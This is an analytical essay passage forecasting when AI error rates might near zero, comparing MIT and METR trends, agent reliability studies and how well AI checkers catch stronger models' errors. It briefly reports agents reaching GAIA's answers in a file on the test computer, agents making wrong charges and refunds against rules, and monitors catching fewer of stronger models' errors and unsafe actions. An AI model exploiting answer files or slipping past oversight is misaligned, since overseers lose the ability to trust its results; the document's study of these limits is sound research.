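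The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and progress may have sped up since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation that found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If workers' ratings had sped up by the same factor, the failure rate on the one-hour task would reach 1% in about spring 2030 instead of mid-2034. That assumption is very uncertain, because the finding concerns one company and its benchmark scores. Mertens and colleagues see reasons to expect a slowdown instead, such as limits on how much more computing power companies can use.

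### Doubts about the ratings

The bar for success is low. The blog post *Rising Tides*, drafted with help from Claude, points out that a "minimally sufficient" legal brief or engineering calculation saves no time if someone still has to check all of it. Progress is slower when the researchers count only work better than an average worker's as success. By that standard, the failure rate halves every 3.2 to 4.5 years.

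The raters may also have missed errors. They read a short answer to an invented scenario, without the files or customers they would have had at work. If they noticed only half of the failures, a measured failure rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 2%, and lowering that to 1% would take about another 1.7 years.

*Rising Tides* adds that raters may have been tired or generous when they judged answers to long tasks. This matters because the study's most surprising result is how little task length affects success. Averaged over all the models, a task that takes ten times as long has a success rate only about 7 percentage points lower. A worker can probably tell whether an email is usable, but may find it hard to say whether 700 words, the most the models could write, would replace a week's work.

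The same post questions the workers' estimates of how long tasks take, citing a one-week estimate for planning a leadership programme that seemed much too long. Such errors would make task length look less important than it is. But the researchers simulated the effect and found that typical estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference between their result and METR's, so bad estimates probably explain only a small part of it.

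The scenarios leave out work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), the announcement of the April version, mentions findings that AI fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Failure rates in real jobs are probably higher than in the survey, but we can't tell from this whether they are falling more slowly.

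### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of task that a model can complete. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI model then tries each task six times, and a computer checks the results. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

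In recent years the horizon has doubled about every four months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an early estimate of 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

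Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off from their jobs to do it. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

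The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the dates for the one-hour task by about five months and leave the length of the wait unchanged.

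Researchers disagree more about whether the doubling will continue. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concludes that growth has already passed its fastest point. METR replies that it has seen no slowdown, and that small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling when an S-curve is fitted to its early, rising part. Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had about twice the horizon of the previous leader. That is evidence against an early slowdown, but it isn't decisive, because the confidence interval includes no improvement at all.

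A milder slowdown is plausible. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow back down in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget and companies can no longer expand it as fast.

### From horizons to failure rates

To work out the failure rate on a one-hour task from a 50% horizon, one also needs to know how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

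In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple rule, which is that an AI model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Success then declines like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. With a horizon of *h* hours, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is

success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

When the failure rate on a one-hour task falls from 35% to 1%, the corresponding horizon grows from 1.6 hours to 69 hours. That is a 43-fold increase, or 5.4 doublings, which takes about 22 months at four months per doubling.

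This rule doesn't fit METR's data well. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. From that, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The model failed at fairly short tasks much more often than a constant failure rate would imply.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest why. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been like a coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have given the same result six times in a row. Some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length. Ord's rule might still hold within each task, at a different rate for each. As tasks get longer, the average success rate would then drop quickly at first, because the model would soon fail most of the tasks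 with high failure rates, and more slowly later, because it would still succeed at many of the tasks with low failure rates.

The two horizons for Opus 4.5 allow a more realistic calculation. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 289 minutes and 4 to 1 at 27 minutes. Going from 289 minutes to 27 takes 3.4 halvings, so each halving multiplies the odds by 1.5. METR's curve is logistic, so this factor is the same at every length. The calculation also assumes that doubling the horizon improves the odds as much as halving the task length. The odds on the one-hour task have to rise 53-fold, which takes 9.8 doublings of the horizon, or about three years and three months.

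Other curves fit the same two horizons. Mertens and colleagues describe a more general version of the constant-failure-rate model, in which the chance of failing per minute can be lower for longer tasks. Fitting this model to Opus 4.5's two horizons gives 11.3 doublings, or 3.8 years.

| Data and assumption | Time from 35% to 1% | Failure rate reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, constant halving time of 2.4 years | 12 years | Around the end of 2036 |
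| MIT, odds of success grow 51% a year | 9.7 years | Mid-2034 |
| METR, failure rate per minute lower on longer tasks | 3.8 years | Mid-2029 |
| METR, logistic curve | 3.3 years | Late 2028 |
| METR, constant failure rate per minute | 1.8 years | Early 2027 |

The METR dates start from the months in 2025 when the horizon was long enough to imply a 35% failure rate on one-hour tasks. They depend on the horizon continuing to double every four months and the curve keeping the same shape. If the doubling time went back to seven months, METR's earlier estimate, the logistic figure would rise from 3.3 to 5.7 years.

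The logistic calculation also extends far beyond METR's measurements. A model would need a 50% horizon of about 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to fail only 1% of one-hour tasks. The hardest tasks in METR's suite last spring took people about 30 hours.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty increases steadily with length outside that range. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly the easier kind. The growth from o1 to Opus 4.6 was the harder kind and was still faster, which makes recent progress look more impressive. But nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks that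 take hundreds of hours.

### Why the dates differ

In the July version of the MIT study, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's estimate of four months. Faster growth in METR's results is therefore not the explanation.

The difference comes from how steeply success declines with task length. Doubling the length of a task lowers the odds of success by a third in METR's data for Opus 4.5, but by only about 9% in the MIT data. Doubling the horizon therefore improves the odds on a one-hour task by 50% in METR's data and by about 10% in MIT's. If METR's horizon kept doubling every four months but success declined with length as gradually as in MIT's data, the failure rate on the one-hour task would take about 14 years to reach 1%.

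Horizons aren't a good measure of progress when the curve is this flat. The April version put the 50% horizon of mid-2024 models at three to four hours, while the coefficients in the July version imply about 30 hours for the same models. More ratings had raised the curve slightly, which moved the point where it crossed 50% a long way. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates for this reason.

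The two sources give similar failure rates for the recent past. On one-hour tasks in February 2026, the MIT trend gives about 24%, and METR's logistic curve gives about 19% for Opus 4.6. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks are so different, but it means the sources differ mainly on how quickly the remaining failures will disappear.

Part of it may come from the scoring. A computer gives the same verdict every time, while people disagree, and the MIT study has almost exactly one rating per answer, so we can't tell from it how often two workers would disagree. Suppose raters get one verdict in five wrong at random. A true success rate of 95% on short tasks would then look like 77%, while a true rate of 50% on long tasks would still look like 50%. Success would seem to drop less as tasks get longer than it really does, and to improve more slowly over time. Even a perfect model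 would score only 80%. If the MIT ratings contain much of this noise, failures are falling faster than the study suggests.

Automatic scoring has the opposite fault, because it can approve work that a colleague would send back. METR reports that AI agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that tasks a computer can score require little judgement, and that mistakes on METR's tasks rarely have the consequences they would in real work. He also criticises METR for timing a small, unrepresentative group of people.

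The choice of tasks probably matters more than either kind of scoring. Developers can train models directly on software problems whose answers a computer can check, and METR's original suite consists mostly of such problems. The models did much worse on the more open-ended tasks in the November update. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This evidence is limited because it covers only four months at one company, but it does come from real work.

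For most ordinary tasks, the MIT trend therefore seems the better guide, though it may be pessimistic if progress has sped up or the ratings are noisy. METR's trend is more relevant to programmers whose work comes with thorough tests. Even for them, a 1% failure rate in 2027 looks unlikely, because that forecast assumes a constant failure rate per minute, which METR's own results contradict.

### A test that could separate the trends

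Researchers could learn within about a year which trend ordinary work follows. They would need several hundred one-hour tasks from many occupations, with the files and software that people normally use. They would time workers doing the tasks to measure how long they take. Two raters would judge each answer independently, and a third person would check it against the source material. Mixing in some unlabelled answers by good human workers would also let the researchers measure how often raters reject acceptable work.

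The best models a year later would then attempt the same tasks. If the first models failed 25% of them, the new ones would fail about 18% under the MIT trend and about 9% under METR's logistic curve. With 500 tasks, chance would rarely move either result by more than three or four percentage points, so the two predictions would be easy to tell apart.

Confirming a failure rate of 1% would be much harder. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because faulty tasks would skew the result too much. If one task in a hundred had a wrong answer key, a perfect model would appear to fail 1% of the time.

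## Whether error rates fall evenly across kinds of task

The MIT and METR trends differ largely because the two groups chose different tasks. If that choice can move the projected date of near-perfect work by years, a single failure rate for AI hides large differences between tasks. In 2026, AI models came close to a perfect score on research-level mathematics, while models released that spring were still getting airline customers' refunds wrong.

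### Work that a system can check for itself

Easy automatic checks help both during training and while the model works, and they seem to matter more while it works. Redwood Research compares tasks that a model can check as it works, tasks that only the developer can check during training, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. The author thinks performance drops much more when the model can no longer check its own work than when the developer can't check it either.

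A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a model makes a mistake in 2% of them. It completes the job without a mistake 13% of the time. If better training halves its error rate, that rises to 37%. If the model instead keeps its original error rate, but tests its work after each step, detects 95% of its mistakes and fixes those, it succeeds 90% of the time.

A model can write much software by repeated testing and fixing. It writes a set of tests, runs its program, fixes what failed and repeats, so a bad early decision rarely ruins the result. This method works less well for programs whose parts run on many machines at once, because a programmer has to understand the whole design before building any piece.

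As of 1 March 2026, the Redwood author estimated the 50% time horizon at between a month and several years on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and the author had expected it to be about four times. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Together these estimates imply that the horizon differs by 40 to 60 times between two kinds of work the same company might do. They are one person's estimates, and nobody else can reproduce them because the author has not said what the largest test projects were.

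The author's set-up completed months' worth of software work but did much worse when success depended on choosing what to try. On an AI research problem that people had already optimised well, it made between a few days' and slightly more than a week's progress, mostly by adjusting existing solutions. The author thinks models' judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability. One possible reason is that a model gets most of its judgement from its initial training on text, where progress may be two or three times slower than in AI overall.

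Error rates can fall very low in mathematics with definite answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. But a near-perfect score can come partly from memory. Astra also had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old software flaws might have affected the result, so it built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026.

Even checks that take little effort don't eliminate errors on large jobs. The Redwood author expected that by the end of 2026, models would succeed half the time at the favourable kind of software task if it would take a person years or decades, but 90% of the time only if it would take hours or days. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a similar drop. On the logistic curve fitted to them, a model that completes 2,000-hour tasks half the time would reach 90% success only on tasks of about 47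 hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 47 minutes. A model that keeps finding and repairing its own mistakes might do better than this curve implies.

### Recalling facts

Factual questions are easy to grade because a developer needs only an answer key, but models have improved at them much less steadily. Metz and Weise reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 answered 33% of the questions wrong in a company test about public figures. Its predecessor did better on that test, although o3 was stronger in other areas.

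Redwood's distinction helps explain this. A developer can check a politician's date of birth against the answer key, but a model answering from memory has nothing to check it against.

OpenAI's later models gave fewer wrong answers, partly because they declined to answer more often. The best independent record is AA-Omniscience, the test in which models can't look anything up. It has 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, the humanities, software engineering, and science and engineering, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. A model's net score is its right answers minus its wrong answers per 100 questions. When the test appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

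Artificial Analysis publishes the net scores and accuracy of the leading models, and the remaining columns are calculated from these by subtraction. If a model isn't among the three most accurate, its accuracy can't be higher than the third-place model's, which limits how many wrong answers it could have given.

| Date | Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 56 | About 43 | About 1 |
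| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | At most 56 | At most 23 | At least 21 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 | At most 65 | At most 21 | At least 14 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave roughly half as many wrong answers because it declined to answer far more often. Over the next five months, the highest accuracy on the test rose from 57% to 67%. Fable 5.1, which set that record, still gave about as many wrong answers as Gemini 3.1 Pro, because its additional correct answers mostly replaced non-answers. So accuracy has risen fairly steadily, while the number of wrong answers has depended more on how readily each developer's model guesses.

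In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, so later scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Because the change lowered most models' scores, Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 in November understates its lead over the September models. A score of 54 means that at most 23% of its answers to the harder set were wrong. Models don't seem to have memorised the published questions, because across 86 models the average score on them differed by only 0.2 points from the average on the company's private questions.

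Error rates also vary within factual recall. Errors on the deleted expert-level questions had become so rare that there was no point testing models on those questions, but even the best models get about a fifth of the rest wrong.

### More accurate but hardly more dependable

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, measures the way agents fail separately from how often they fail. Suppose an agent fails at a tenth of its tasks. If it always fails at the same tenth, a company can give those tasks to people, but if it fails at a different tenth each day, somebody has to check everything it does.

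The final version of the paper covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first version, from February 2026, covered 14. Each model attempted every task five times. The 165 tasks in GAIA require an agent to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with an airline's customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained errors.

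They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Change over about two years |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same result, follow the same steps and cost the same | Little |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded requests | Faults and formats nearly solved, rewording still a problem for many models |
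| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher on tasks it gets right | The match has improved, but on GAIA agents are no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | Far fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

The overall reliability score averages the first three. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.85, a much narrower range than accuracy, which runs from 12.9% to 79.2%. Newer models have made moderate gains on τ-bench. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

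GPT-5.5's consistency also varies widely by task. On Princeton University's *Agent* page, it scores 0.84 for consistency with the airline's customers but only 0.61 on GAIA. A customer service agent has a short list of permitted actions, whereas an agent searching the web can go wrong in many more ways.

These scores are easy to misread. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency in outcome is

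consistency = (2*p* − 1)².

The consistency score is 1 when an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task, and also when it fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The least accurate and most accurate agents on GAIA both score 0.84. The least accurate one is consistent mainly because it fails so often, at 87 tasks in 100, compared with 21 for the most accurate. A user would notice that large improvement, but the consistency score leaves it out by design.

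Consistency can't stay flat if accuracy keeps rising. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time must have an average consistency of at least 0.96, no matter how its failures are spread. At 79% accuracy, the minimum is only about 0.34. The finding therefore describes agents that still fail fairly often, and doesn't show that unpredictable failures would persist if accuracy came close to 100%. Rabanser and his co-authors accept this but expect agents to remain far from that point, partly because researchers keep writing harder tests.

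Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also admit in *New Paper*, their summary of the first version, that slow progress in reliability may not be slow in absolute terms. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt that progress will follow that line and expect, like Karpathy, that each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be as hard as the last. They think agents need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time to do high-stakes work without supervision, and that today's agents aren't on course to reach that.

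The researchers have publicly corrected two problems with the study. Several readers pointed out that the original formula gave a consistency of zero to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes in five counted the same as three. The researchers also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer and in copies online, and they blocked access to both. The main finding held after both corrections. It still comes from only two tests, and with 26 airline tasks, a single task changes the score by almost four percentage points.

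On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating good results from bad ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. Even a perfectly calibrated agent can have this problem. If an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but a supervisor can't use its confidence to choose which results to check.

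### Errors that return and errors that come and go

In 2024, ten journalists asked New York City's chatbot for businesses the same question and got different answers, all of them wrong. The chatbot was systematically wrong on this question, but which wrong answer it gave was random.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. They ask the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

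error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Its average is 0.8, so the squared bias is 0.04. The variance is 0.16, so the total error is 0.20. Variance, the random part, makes up 80% of that total.

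Two models can have the same failure rate but very different random shares.

| | Always wrong on 2 questions in 10 | Wrong 20% of the time on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with one attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Random share of the error | 0% | 80% |
| Failure rate with a majority vote of 5 attempts | 20% | 5.8% |
| Failure rate with a majority vote of 11 attempts | 20% | 1.2% |

Paying for eleven attempts can nearly eliminate the second model's errors without new training, but more attempts don't reduce the first model's errors.

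The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and repairing real software. They scored each repair by which automated tests it passed.

The clearest result is that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but a much larger share of their error was random.

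Telling models to think for longer, by contrast, improved performance and slightly reduced the random share in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the extra thinking gives a model more chances to notice a mistake and go back, but they didn't test this.

As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the random share of errors fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. The random share can rise even if random errors become rarer, as long as systematic errors fall faster, just as the share of subtle errors rises when developers remove the obvious ones.

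On hard questions, then, training seems to remove systematic errors faster than random ones. That should be good news, because averaging repeated answers can remove random errors. Averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged.

Repeating a task and taking the most common answer works only when the attempts have no consequences, as when a student asks a question eleven times. An airline can't process a refund eleven times and keep the most common result. Long real-world jobs involve actions that nobody can undo, and they also have the conditions under which random errors are most common. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to fail at such work in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

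Their models date from 2025, and they didn't investigate why length and randomness go together. Still, the Princeton team independently found that larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. The team had switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice where it could, but tiny rounding differences and the load on a company's servers still made some attempts take a different course.

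### Easy tasks that still go wrong

A system that solves hard problems can still fail at easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Newer models did better overall, but the researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for users to count on a correct answer. The newer models were also less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

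Those models are long out of date. The Princeton results cover part of the same question up to May 2026. The researchers also reworded each task as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, typos and phrases such as "latest census pls". The rewording was meant to keep the meaning, so an agent that had solved the original should have found the new version just as easy. The three most accurate agents on GAIA solved between 4% and 14% fewer tasks after the rewording. The agent with the highest overall reliability solved 23% fewer, and its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%. The same agents lost almost no accuracy when their tools broke down, though GPT-4o wrote the reworded tasks and may have garbled some of them.

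Arithmetic is another example. On τ-bench, every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A person would find it far easier to work out a refund than to solve any problem in FrontierMath. But the refund depends on the fare, the airline's rules and what the customer said several messages earlier, whereas a mathematical problem includes all the information needed to solve it.

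Similarly, Redwood's author noticed in March 2026 that the AI made mistakes on the software projects that would have been fairly obvious to a person who had barely followed the project, often because it had lost track of the overall aim. Fithian found that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. So the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether a model will get it right, especially for short tasks.

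If failures are scattered among easy tasks, a manager can't make a job safe for AI just by choosing a simple one. This complicates the forecast, because people often expect AI to become safe to use for easy work first and harder work later.

### Near zero, falling and flat

The evidence from 2026 puts different kinds of error at very different stages.

| Stage | Kind of task or error | Most recent result |
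|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Research mathematics with definite answers | GPT-6 Astra missed 2.4% on FrontierMath's hardest tier |
| Near zero | Inventing academic references | New models do it never or almost never |
| Near zero | Giving up when a tool fails | The three most accurate agents on GAIA kept at least 99% of their accuracy |
| Falling, but far from zero | Recalling expert-level facts without a search engine | The best models are wrong about a fifth of the time |
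| Falling, but far from zero | Replies to clinicians | Astra removed 11% of its predecessor's shortfall |
| Falling, but far from zero | Wrong charges and refunds | Less frequent in the newest models, but still the most common violation |
| Flat or nearly flat | Getting the same result twice on open-ended tasks | Barely any improvement on GAIA in about two years |
| Flat or nearly flat | Knowing which of its own answers are wrong | No clear improvement on GAIA, and some recent models are worse |

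Easy checking explains much of this pattern but not all of it. Developers can measure consistency automatically by running a task twice, yet it has hardly improved. The Princeton researchers suggest that developers haven't been aiming for it, whereas the progress in calibration and safety looks deliberate. If they are right, consistency could improve quickly once customers demand it.

When an organisation gives AI a mixture of work, the kind of task that improves most slowly soon accounts for most of the failures. Suppose a firm's AI fails at 1% of requests in 40% of its work, 10% in another 40%, and 25% in the remaining 20%. Its overall failure rate is 9.4%. If the middle group's failure rate falls to 1% and the last group's doesn't improve, the overall rate falls to 5.8%. Errors would then have almost disappeared from four fifths of the firm's requests, as the forecast predicts, but about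 one in 17 of all its requests would still fail.

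## Whether the errors of stronger systems are harder to notice

A firm whose AI fails on one request in 17 can correct most of those failures if its staff notice them. Suppose the staff used to catch 60% of the AI's errors and now catch 30%. This drop could have happened in three ways.

The errors may have become subtler, so that a wrong answer to the same question now takes more effort to detect. The mix of errors may have changed, because developers removed the kinds that people spot easily. In the earlier example of graders and two rounds of training, this change in the mix alone cut the catch rate from 76% to 24%. Or the staff may be paying less attention, perhaps because the AI is nearly always right.

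A change in the mix of errors does the least harm, because the errors people miss were there before and are no more numerous. Subtler errors and fading attention can each make people miss more errors than before.

| Reason for a lower catch rate | Can people end up missing more errors than before? | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtler errors | Yes | Give one checker wrong answers to the same questions from weaker and stronger models |
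| A changed mix of errors | No | Compare how often readers catch different kinds of error |
| Less attention | Yes | Show people the same errors under different conditions |

### Models judging one another's answers

Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether stronger models make subtler errors. They tested 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level questions from 14 subjects and 901 problems in logic, reading and graduate-level science. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. All 15 models then judged samples of these attempts without seeing the correct answers.

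For each pair of models, the researchers measured the catch rate and the share of right answers that the checker accepted. The two rates depended on different things.

Checkers accepted more right answers when the problem was easy. They often worked out their own answer and rejected any that differed, so a checker that made a mistake could reject a right answer. In one problem, two people each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. The first moves a random ball into the second's bag, and the second then moves a random ball back. The bags match again with a probability of one third, because two of the six balls in the second bag have the right colour. A small model got this right, but GPT-4o calculated one fifth and rejected the small model's answer. On hard problems, GPT-4o's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where it rejected a right answer.

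Checkers caught a smaller share of wrong answers as the answering model got stronger, but that share showed no steady relation to difficulty. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The same decline appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every checker.

Stronger and weaker models get different problems wrong, so the researchers compared catch rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. They used one wrong answer per model for each problem, so that a model that failed many times on one problem didn't count for more. A different mix of problems therefore can't explain the result, and neither can boredom, because the checkers were programs.

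The fall from 68% to 17% may still exaggerate the effect. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same family of models, and a checker may be less likely to catch mistakes that it would have made itself. Zhou and colleagues mention separate research that found checking works particularly well when the two models come from different families. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because checkers from other families also caught fewer of the stronger models' errors.

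The researchers suggest that weak models' errors are easier to notice. A weak model may contradict itself, get a simple sum wrong or never reach a final answer, while a strong model that overlooks a case at the start goes on to give a well-organized argument that depends on the oversight. To test this, they had GPT-4.1-mini look for such surface errors in 98,782 wrong answers, and found that they became less common as the answering models got stronger. This count depends on another AI checker, which may have missed more of the errors in well-written answers.

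The loss of surface slips could reflect a change in the mix of errors on the same problems. A stronger model may have stopped making the obvious errors and kept the rest, or it may make new errors that are better hidden. The catch rates alone can't show which happened, but counting the missed errors would. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B fails on 60 of 100 attempts, so the checker misses 19 errors. If Qwen3-32B fails on 23 attempts, the checker again misses 19, and the disappearance of obvious errors is enough to explain the lower catch rate. If Qwen3-32B fails on 40, the checker misses 33, and at least 14 of those errors are either new or used to be visible.

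The checker missed 32% of the Llama model's errors and 83% of the Qwen model's, so fewer of the Qwen model's errors get past the checker only if it makes less than about two fifths as many errors as the Llama model.

In an experiment on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead shrank to 2.5 points. Part of that narrowing would have happened even if both models' errors were equally easy to notice, because a filter has more errors to remove from a weaker model's answers. The larger model was still ahead after filtering, so its users would have been better off even though its errors were harder to notice.

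The models in this study are old, and each question had one known answer, which most office work does not. The researchers repeated the mathematics part with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and saw the same pattern. OpenAI's Auto-review figures are weak evidence of this pattern in 2026 models, since Auto-review removed a smaller share of GPT-6 Astra's unsafe actions than of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Whether better checkers keep up

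Zhou and colleagues held the checker fixed while the answering model improved. In practice both improve, and a firm that buys a better model to write its reports can also use it to check them. Averaged over all problems, models' checking ability rose almost linearly with their problem-solving ability.

However, the gain was very uneven. The researchers measured it with balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two rates, and guessing would score 50%. Their mathematics examples compare pairs of checkers on problems of different difficulty.

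| How often the 15 models solve the problems | How often each of two checkers solves them | Balanced accuracy of the two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% of attempts | About 40% and 60% | About 70% for both |
| 40% to 50% of attempts | About 50% and 80% | About 70% and 75% |
| 90% to 100% of attempts | Nearly 100% for both | About 10 points apart |

On the hard problems, greater skill at solving did not improve checking. On the easiest ones, two checkers that could both solve nearly everything still differed in how well they judged other models' answers. Evidently, a model can know the right answer and still accept a wrong one that comes with a good argument.

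A stronger checker also helps less when the answering model is strong. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the answering models improved. On logic and reading problems answered by the strongest model, both checkers caught fewer than half of the errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict were more promising checkers. They caught more errors on easier problems, which the other checkers had not done consistently. They still caught fewer errors from stronger models, but their catch rates seem to have fallen less than the other checkers' did.

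Optimists can reasonably reply that as models improve, problems that are hard today will become moderately difficult, and in that range better solvers are also better checkers. This reply is weaker for work at the limit of what the best models can do, where the checker is likely to struggle too. A good AI checker also doesn't necessarily make people better at checking. In the experiment that Illingworth describes, people caught fewer wrong answers with an AI assistant than on their own.

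### Omissions

People find some kinds of error much harder to see than others, whichever model makes them. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured this by planting errors in AI-written explanations. They had GPT-4V explain step by step whether the behaviour was acceptable in 400 moral scenarios, each consisting of a picture and a short text. After checking that the explanations were sound, they edited some of them by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text.

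Each of 800 online workers saw a single explanation and answered whether it contained "a factual or logical error". Of the workers who saw an unedited explanation, 15.5% reported an error anyway. If we assume that readers who miss a planted error still report one at that rate, we can estimate how many actually noticed it.

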